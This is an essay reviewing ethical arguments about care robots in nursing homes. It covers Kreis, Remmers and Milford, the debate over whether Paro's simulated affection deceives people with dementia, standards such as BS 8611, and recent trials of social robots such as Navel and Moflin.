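Kreis takes her fourth objection from the German nursing expert Adelheid von Stösser. In 2011, von Stösser warned that robots would reduce patients to things to wash, put in nappies and dress. She considered it realistic that homes would sedate people with dementia until they let a robot wash them without trouble. Kreis explains that this would violate their dignity because it treats them as objects, which have none, and because a robot that attends only to the body ignores fear, restlessness and anger. A carer who washes someone by hand can also notice how that person is, physically and mentally, and a home loses that opportunity when it gives the job to a robot like Cody.

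Kreis replies that people can treat patients as objects without any robot. For her, the relationship between carer and patient is what matters, and it can be good even when a robot is used. A robot can even help patients feel less like objects if they control it themselves. Patients who can start a washing robot when they want no longer have to wait for a carer, and may be spared some embarrassment.

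Kreis admits that robots can also take decisions away from the people they help. In her example, a robot hands a physically disabled man a fresh shirt from the wardrobe. He no longer has to call a carer, but if the robot picks the shirt itself, it makes a choice that was his. Kreis still counts this as a gain in independence. She could have added that the loss is avoidable, since the robot could show him two shirts or let him name one. A hurried carer may also pick the shirt for him, but a manufacturer can correct the problem in every robot at once.

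Her reply is convincing for people who can operate a robot, but von Stösser was mainly worried about people who cannot and whose robot would be controlled by somebody else. The German Ethics Council treats consent as decisive. It writes that patients may feel treated like objects if a robot moves or handles them without their agreement. When a patient cannot consent, the Council wants relatives, nurses and doctors to help judge the patient's well-being according to his or her presumed wishes. This takes longer than switching on a robot, but it protects the patients von Stösser was worried about.

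The public is less hostile to robots in intimate care than von Stösser's warning might suggest. The Council cites a representative survey by Germany's Centre for Quality in Care in which three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds patients to eat, drink or take medicine, and half approved of one that helps them go to the toilet. However, respondents were judging a hypothetical, technically mature robot, and many did not need care themselves.

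### Who would enforce the conditions?

Kreis calls for guidelines that secure the benefits of robots and rule out the harm. She doesn't say who should write them or who should check that care homes follow them. Two other chapters of the volume help answer these questions.

Bernd Carsten Stahl of De Montfort University in Leicester starts from "responsible research and innovation", an approach that the European Union built into its research funding. Researchers are supposed to anticipate the consequences of their work, reflect on its purpose, involve the people it affects and act on what they learn. Stahl examines the British Standards Institution's BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and asks whether it can put this approach into practice for care robots.

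In that edition, ethical harm means anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being, including deception, humiliation and embarrassment. Designers assess the risk of each hazard on a list, choose a way to reduce it and check whether that works. For Zora, a manufacturer might list deception as a hazard and add a light that shows when someone is listening. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. As a rule of thumb, a task should not be riskier when a robot does it than when a human does.

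Stahl judges the standard positively, partly because engineers are used to working with standards. But he finds that it gives little guidance when values conflict, such as a patient's privacy and the duty to look after her. He also criticises its focus on risks, because it leaves out how much a society is willing to spend on caring for old people. He analyses only the text of the standard, so his analysis does not show whether it has changed any robot.

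On 27 March 2023, BSI replaced the 2016 edition with *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), which the German standards institute DIN lists as current. BSI revised the table of hazards and two other parts to help users identify ethical risks, and the standard is now also meant for operators and system integrators, as well as designers and managers. It is still guidance, so a company can ignore it unless a contract or law requires compliance. Such a standard suits Kreis's conditions about hidden addressees and shirts, which designers can build into a machine, but it can do little about the number of residents per carer.

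Ethics commissions have addressed homes and politicians more directly. According to the German Ethics Council, the Austrian Bioethics Commission recommended in 2018 that robots be easy to adapt to changing needs, that data protection be adequate and that people recognise how diverse old people are. In March 2020, the German Ethics Council (2020) concluded that robots must not replace relationships between people, that homes must not use them against the will of patients or carers, and that they should not serve merely to maximise efficiency. The Council saw the value of robots more in promoting good care than in ending the staff shortage, and wanted training for nurses and a review of liability rules.

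On staffing, the German Ethics Council comes close to Kreis. It cites nursing researchers who hold that financial or organisational reasons, such as the chance to cut staff, cannot justify a robot on their own. Homes should keep reviewing each decision against the patient's needs. The Council asks for less than Kreis in requiring that a robot promote the patient's well-being "or at least" not compromise it. The participants in a German citizens' conference were stricter. Their *Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care* accepts social robots only where they have proven added value for both the patient and the carer.

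None of these recommendations is binding on care homes. Christoph Kehl, who works for the German parliament's technology assessment office, had already called the role of ethics ambivalent in *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* ("Paths to Responsible Research and Development in Care Robotics"), his chapter in the 2018 volume. Developers need ethical guidance, but philosophers have spent much of their effort on distant scenarios such as the Sparrows' imagined home, where "people are washed by robots, fed by robots, monitored by robots". Nearly everyone rejects fully automated care, and developers rarely aim for it. On harder questions, such as those raised when a therapy robot deceives someone with dementia, Kehl found only very unspecific guidelines.

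He also describes the MEESTAR method, in which the people involved in a project rate a technology in a workshop on seven dimensions, including care, autonomy and justice. The method reveals conflicts but is deliberately not meant to produce a general verdict. Ethicists moderate rather than judge. Kehl thinks research programmes now discuss how to use robots in care, while Germany has not had a broad public debate about whether to use them.

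German law may make it harder for homes to give residents the time that robots save. Since January 2017, long-term care insurance has measured people's needs by how independently they can manage, instead of by the minutes of help they require, and assessors take technical aids into account. Kehl cites the ethicist Arne Manzeschke's concern that machines could therefore support more and more everyday activities while people receive less human help. A robot that brings a resident her drinks might then reduce her claim to a carer's time, and the home would have no saved minutes to give back to her.

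## Remmers's position: robots should not replace the caring relationship

Kreis wants carers to use the time that robots save them to be with residents. Hartmut Remmers, a nursing scientist at the University of Osnabrück, asks what carers do for patients in that time and whether a machine could do any of it. In chapter 9 of the 2018 volume, Remmers welcomes robots that lift and carry but does not want them to take over the personal encounter between carer and patient.

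Remmers considers it legitimate for administrators to hope that machines will make up part of the shortage of nursing staff, citing estimates that the profession will lack between 300,000 and 500,000 full-time staff by 2030. But he notes that representatives of high-tech companies were prominent in setting the European Union's agenda for such machines, while organisations of old people and of the caring professions had only a marginal role. He therefore insists on asking from whose perspective a robot is judged to be good.

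### Why nursing and technology fit together only in part

Remmers begins by arguing that people need help, attention and recognition from birth, and that crises repeatedly make them dependent. The more they realise how much they depend on each other, the more they realise how easily they can be hurt. He thinks people in a very individualistic culture tend to forget this.

Nursing responds to this dependence, and Remmers calls it relational work at its core, carried out between two bodies. A carer who washes a man's shoulder, for example, feels him tense up and loosens her grip, and he feels that she has noticed. Remmers considers this reciprocity of touching and being touched highly therapeutic. He also acknowledges that the same closeness exposes carers to burnout and gives them power that they can abuse. The work is also hard to plan, because patients' needs recur in cycles but vary with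 the situation, and its results soon disappear.

Technology works differently. Following the philosopher Armin Grunwald, Remmers says that its ideal is to apply the same rule in every situation and so produce the same result. This makes machines reliable and saves people from having to improvise, which is what a hospital wants from a device that dispenses tablets. But a machine can work this way only by ignoring what is special about a situation. A robot that offers a drink every hour does not consider whether the resident who pushes away the fourth glass is in pain, upset or simply not thirsty.

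Remmers concludes that machines are only partly compatible with nursing. He considers nurses' widespread reservations about technology a sound intuition, and thinks assistance systems relieve carers only if they leave more room for what carers perceive with all their senses. He sees the same conflict between nursing and the logic of cost control and administrative planning, so care can fall short of his standard even where no robots are used.

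Studies of nursing usually have to isolate single factors, but Remmers says this often fails because so much happens at once. If he is right, researchers will also struggle to measure what patients lose when a robot takes over, which makes his argument hard to check.

### Care ethics, capabilities and relational autonomy

These claims lead Remmers to care ethics, which starts from human dependence and vulnerability and judges acts by how they affect caring relationships. His version also protects rights that nobody may override. He writes that human life has dignity where people recognise each other, even if one is far more capable than the other.

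Remmers combines care ethics with the capability approach of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who asks what people are actually able to do and be. He uses her approach to criticise engineers who only want to compensate for the deficits of old age. He wants technology to enable people to take part in social life and to set goals they can achieve. One of the machines he describes, the research robot ALIAS, reminds users to take their medicine, which compensates for a failing memory. It also connects them to social networks and offers games, and relatives can operate it remotely. By Nussbaum's standard, these functions matter more than the reminders, provided that users hear from their friends more often.

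Remmers's idea of autonomy follows from this. He imagines someone who can go on living at home thanks to assistive technology. The person is independent and the family feels reassured, but people visit less often and loneliness grows. Care ethics accepts the value of autonomy but questions the picture of life as a "Robinsonade", in which everyone lives like Robinson Crusoe. Remmers prefers relational autonomy, or self-determination that relationships with others make possible. He wants the technology arranged so that it does not leave people lonely. An advance directive protects a decision made years earlier, but relational autonomy also depends on who is there when the decision takes effect.

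To show how much relationships matter, Remmers cites Berkman and Syme's 1979 study, which followed residents of Alameda County, California, for nine years and found that people without social ties had a higher risk of dying early. This finding is a good reason to worry about anything that reduces contact, but it does not show that robots reduce it. Remmers acknowledges that assistive technology need not increase isolation and that each case needs its own assessment.

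### Where Remmers draws the line

Remmers calls machines a blessing when they relieve carers of heavy physical work. He includes robots that lift and reposition patients, and exoskeletons, which are wearable frames that support or amplify a person's movements. An exoskeleton fits his argument especially well because the carer stays at the bedside and still does the lifting. He also considers saving labour justified, and even desirable, if it gives staff more time for the patients who need them most.

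Remmers objects when machines are meant to replace physical closeness, subtle perception or touch that has therapeutic value. He quotes the British philosopher Blay Whitby, who distrusts the motives of people introducing technology as a substitute for human interaction.

Washing shows how difficult this line is to apply. Early in the chapter Remmers grants that patients might welcome a machine for intimate tasks that cause them shame. Yet washing someone involves the closeness and touch that he wants to reserve for people. He sees the problem and asks for clear limits, based partly on how much personal attention a task involves, but he does not say whether a machine should do the washing. The answer probably differs from patient to patient. A woman who dreads being touched by strangers loses little if a machine washes her, but for another patient the morning wash may be the only time that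 day when someone touches her.

Engineers have found lifting difficult to automate, although it ought to be the easy case. Robear never got beyond the prototype stage, and Hug, a more compact lifting robot, failed in tests in Japanese care homes, according to the Austrian press release *Pflegeroboter neu gedacht, frei von Hype* ("Care Robots Rethought, Free of Hype"; OTS, 2026). Both robots took up too much time and were awkward to move. Researchers in Vienna and Linz are now developing new prototypes with carers and residents. Remmers asked for this in 2018 and considered it an ethical duty to involve both groups continuously in developing technology.

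### Why Paro's affection may be degrading

Remmers criticises Paro most sharply. He points out that even people with advanced dementia can show feelings, wishes and dislikes through looks, gestures and facial expressions, which experienced carers learn to read. Paro follows programmed patterns of behaviour, so it cannot judge a situation or adapt its response to how a particular person feels.

Remmers argues that people with dementia depend on elementary, physical affection, which Paro only simulates. The robot produces feelings that other people consider desirable, but it is completely indifferent to the person who has them. Remmers finds this deceptive and says one can regard it as degrading. At the end of the chapter, he asks what right anyone has to manipulate the feelings of very vulnerable people just to calm them briefly.

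The charge combines complaints about pretence and indifference. Calming residents cannot be the problem by itself, since carers also do it with music or a warm bath, and hardly anyone would call that degrading. Kreis's condition that somebody sit with the resident largely resolves the complaint about indifference, but not the one about pretence.

Some might defend the pretence by arguing that patients with dementia and their carers live in different worlds of consciousness anyway. Remmers replies that the question of truthfulness remains, although he accepts that carers can face real moral dilemmas.

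He also calls it completely absurd to compare Paro with a child's soft toy. The British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott described such toys as "transitional objects", which matter for a child's emotional and cognitive development. Remmers sees in them the first imaginative acts of creativity. A woman of 85 with dementia is not at the start of that development. The toy therefore has a different function for a child, but it does not follow that it harms an adult who takes comfort in it. Remmers also does not consider that a soft toy has an advantage over Paro because it involves much less pretence.

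Remmers recommends limiting the use of Paro as far as possible, but does not call for a ban. Part of his reason is that the robot hardly saves carers any time.

### What the trials of Paro found

Remmers cites studies suggesting that people with dementia communicate more, relax and feel less lonely and stressed with Paro, and that it relieves staff. He warns that many of these studies were very small and measured only behaviour. He relies on Baisch and colleagues (2018) for the limits of the effects. They analysed how care homes had used Paro and another robot, Pleo, and according to Remmers, they found that the effects often did not last and that carers saved almost no time.

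He also cites a study by Valentí Soler and colleagues (2015), who compared Paro with the humanoid robot NAO and a live dog. Both robots reduced apathy, but cognitive performance fell significantly in the NAO group. A literature review, *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment*, lists 37 people in day care who had supervised group therapy twice a week for three months, first with NAO and then with Paro. Dementia itself reduces cognitive performance over time, so the decline is weak evidence that NAO caused any harm.

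Wendy Moyle and colleagues in Australia tested the comparison that Remmers rejects in a larger trial (2018). Residents with dementia spent 15 minutes with Paro or a plush toy on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, while a third group received usual care. The daytime measurements covered 67 people with Paro, 55 with the toy and 53 in usual care. Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, report that the trial found greater reductions in daytime and night-time steps and in daytime physical activity. Fewer steps at night probably mean that residents wandered less and slept more. Less movement during the day is harder to interpret, because it could mean that residents were calmer or just more passive, and busy staff might be content with either.

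Lu and colleagues combined 13 studies of companion robots, with between 20 and 214 residents each. Another review, *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, reports that they found a significant change in agitation but not in depression or quality of life. This supports Remmers's caution, since he wants to judge robots by quality of life, including how patients themselves feel.

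The benefits also depend on who gets the robot. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technologies for people with dementia and their carers, describes a ten-week programme in which people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. The researchers advised homes not to use it with highly agitated residents. In another study in the review, trained nurses led group activities with Paro, and participants with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and took fewer psychotropic drugs. Fewer drugs would be a considerable benefit, though the nurses may have contributed as much to it as the robot.

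Remmers and Kreis would both be uneasy about a 2026 trial because the residents used Paro without health professionals. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reports data on 85 participants in six facilities, which were randomly assigned to one or three sessions a week for a month. In the group with three sessions, the caregiver burden score fell by 3.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Symptom severity fell by 1.98 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). All six facilities used Paro, so the trial compares more sessions with fewer, not Paro with a visit from a person. The burden score also does not measure time spent, so the result does not contradict Baisch's finding about time.

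Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, came closer to the comparison that matters to Remmers. They gave 45 hospital patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour sessions with Paro, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. Even a clear advantage for the robot would not refute Remmers, because the research assistant was a stranger rather than a nurse who knew the patient.

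### Do people with dementia know that it is a robot?

The charge of deception depends on patients being mistaken about what the robot is. Heidrun Becker, who wrote the volume's chapter on the hopes and fears of patients, relatives and staff, describes an ethnographic study in which people with dementia recognised robots as devices. She also discusses the conflict between well-being and dignity that arises when a robot benefits someone in a way that others find undignified.

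If a resident knows that the seal Paro is a machine and strokes it anyway, nobody has deceived her about what it is, and her pleasure in it needs no more justification than anyone else's. For such residents, the conflict that Becker discusses largely disappears. But one study cannot show that everyone with dementia knows Paro is a machine, or knows it at every stage of the illness. A resident may call Paro a toy in the morning and worry in the evening that it has not eaten. She may also know that it is a machine and still believe that it is fond of her.

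So carers have to find out what each resident believes about the robot, which they can do fairly easily by listening to how she talks to it and about it. Remmers's complaint about indifference still applies if a resident knows that Paro does not care about her, but it is much weaker when she is not deceived. People enjoy plenty of things that do not care about them, and Paro's indifference becomes a serious problem only if the robot is their only company.

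### Robots that hold conversations

In 2018 Remmers expected that robots might one day adapt to their surroundings, and that his description of their behaviour as rigid might then no longer apply. Some care homes now use such robots. The robot Willi talks, recognises faces and remembers earlier conversations, although the technology is "far from perfect", according to DW's *AI in nursing homes* (2026). In Saxony, the Johanniter, a Christian aid organisation, are testing the robot Navel in Radebeul, Zittau and Heidenau. It can hold conversations on its own, accompany memory games and encourage people to sing together, according to Radio Dresden's *Sachsens Johanniter testen Roboter in der Seniorenbetreuung* ("Saxony's Johanniter Test Robots in the Care of Old People", November 2026). Its maker counted 100 Navel robots in daily use in care homes in March, according to heise online's *Soon 100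 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*.

The technical premise of 2018, that a robot gives everybody the same answer, is out of date for robots that can use what a resident told them last week. Remmers's ethical objection, however, gets stronger as the machines improve, because a robot that talks better is easier to mistake for someone who cares. In a footnote he considers replacing Paro with a humanoid robot that learns. People would have to treat such a robot like a human being, which he calls devastating for patients with dementia, because professional carers reflect on what they do and adjust it to the situation. Becker's evidence may also not carry over from the robots in that study to a machine that can talk with a resident about her grandchildren by name.

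The results so far are modest. A team at Kiel University of Applied Sciences tested Charlie and other robots in care homes. Gaby Lenz, a professor of social work there, told idw that the participants enjoyed the robot, moved more and felt less lonely. One home in the region has made Charlie a fixed part of its weekly programme. This is encouraging, but it is the project team's own assessment. In a separate study, *From idle to interaction*, Manavi, Carros and colleagues spent ten weeks evaluating prototype apps for a social robot with ten residents who had mild cognitive impairment. These residents are probably the people least likely to mistake a robot for a person.

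The Evangelische Heimstiftung, one of Germany's largest non-profit care providers, has tried Navel in two homes. IFR's *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study on the website of the robotics industry's international federation, focuses on how residents and staff see the robot's acceptance, everyday use, benefits and limitations. This is useful to know, but Remmers explicitly separates whether people accept a technology from whether it is right to use it. The study in Saxony, which runs until the end of 2028, is also meant to determine how far the robot relieves staff. That would at least test his claim about time. The Johanniter stress that Navel should supplement human attention, and residents take part voluntarily.

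Moflin, a small furry robot that responds to voices and touch, is closer to Paro. A care home in Hamburg is testing it, and RTL's *Haralds Kuschelfreund ist die KI* (2026) ("Harald's Cuddly Friend Is AI") features a pensioner who proudly owns one. If Harald wanted the robot himself and knows what it is, nobody is manipulating his feelings for the convenience of a ward, and Remmers's objection hardly applies to him. *Exploring the potential of the socially assistive robot “Moflin”* reports that carers in three Swiss homes used the robot to calm and stimulate residents. The researchers interviewed the carers and observed them at work, so the study shows what carers found Moflin useful for, but not how residents experienced it.

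### Milford and the "dirty work"

Stephen Milford, a theologian and bioethicist at the University of Basel, defends a stricter version of Remmers's position. In his September 2026 interview with Reinboth for the magazine Krautreporter, he has no objection to robots that carry samples through a hospital or might one day fold sheets, and regards them as tools, like computers. He objects to humanoid robots that do what he calls the dirty work of cleaning people who cannot control their bladder or bowels, or have vomited.

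Milford says that Western societies regard these fluids as contaminating and leave the work to badly paid, marginalised people, often from abroad. He thinks giving it to robots would continue this habit. He does not want robots to do the "ugly" part of care while people do the "beautiful" part, with a carer fetching a cup of tea as the machine cleans the patient. He believes everyone should practise helping vulnerable people and being vulnerable in front of others. He admits that he finds this embarrassing too, and that his conviction goes back to an illness during which his wife nursed him, a basis he calls unscientific.

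Milford rules out robots for intimate care, which Remmers thought some patients might welcome. He also explains why washing should belong to the core of nursing even when the patient would prefer a machine, a question Remmers leaves open. In his view, handing washing over to a machine also harms the people who no longer have to do it.

Reinboth asked Milford what entitles him to tell people what they should want. Milford replied that autonomy is the most important principle in medical ethics but that the law still makes people wear seat belts. The comparison is weak because a seat belt prevents death and injury with very little inconvenience to the wearer, whereas the harm of being cleaned by a machine is disputed, and a patient who has to accept a human carer against her will may feel ashamed every day. He gave a better example in the rules that already guarantee people in care a certain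 amount of space and food without forcing them to use it. A right to be washed by a person would work the same way, and people could still choose the robot.

The right would be of little use if there were nobody to do the washing. Alexander König, the robotics professor in Munich, warned in his interview with ntv that the choice may one day be between robots and no care. Milford argues for human contact "whenever it is possible" (translated). Taken literally, that allows a robot to change a wet bed at night if no carer can come, although Reinboth introduces him as someone who thinks no robot should ever change a nappy. One of the magazine's readers, Maria, had asked whether robots would make it realistic within ten years for people to go on living at home. She wrote that she would not mind that for herself, as long as human carers also visited.
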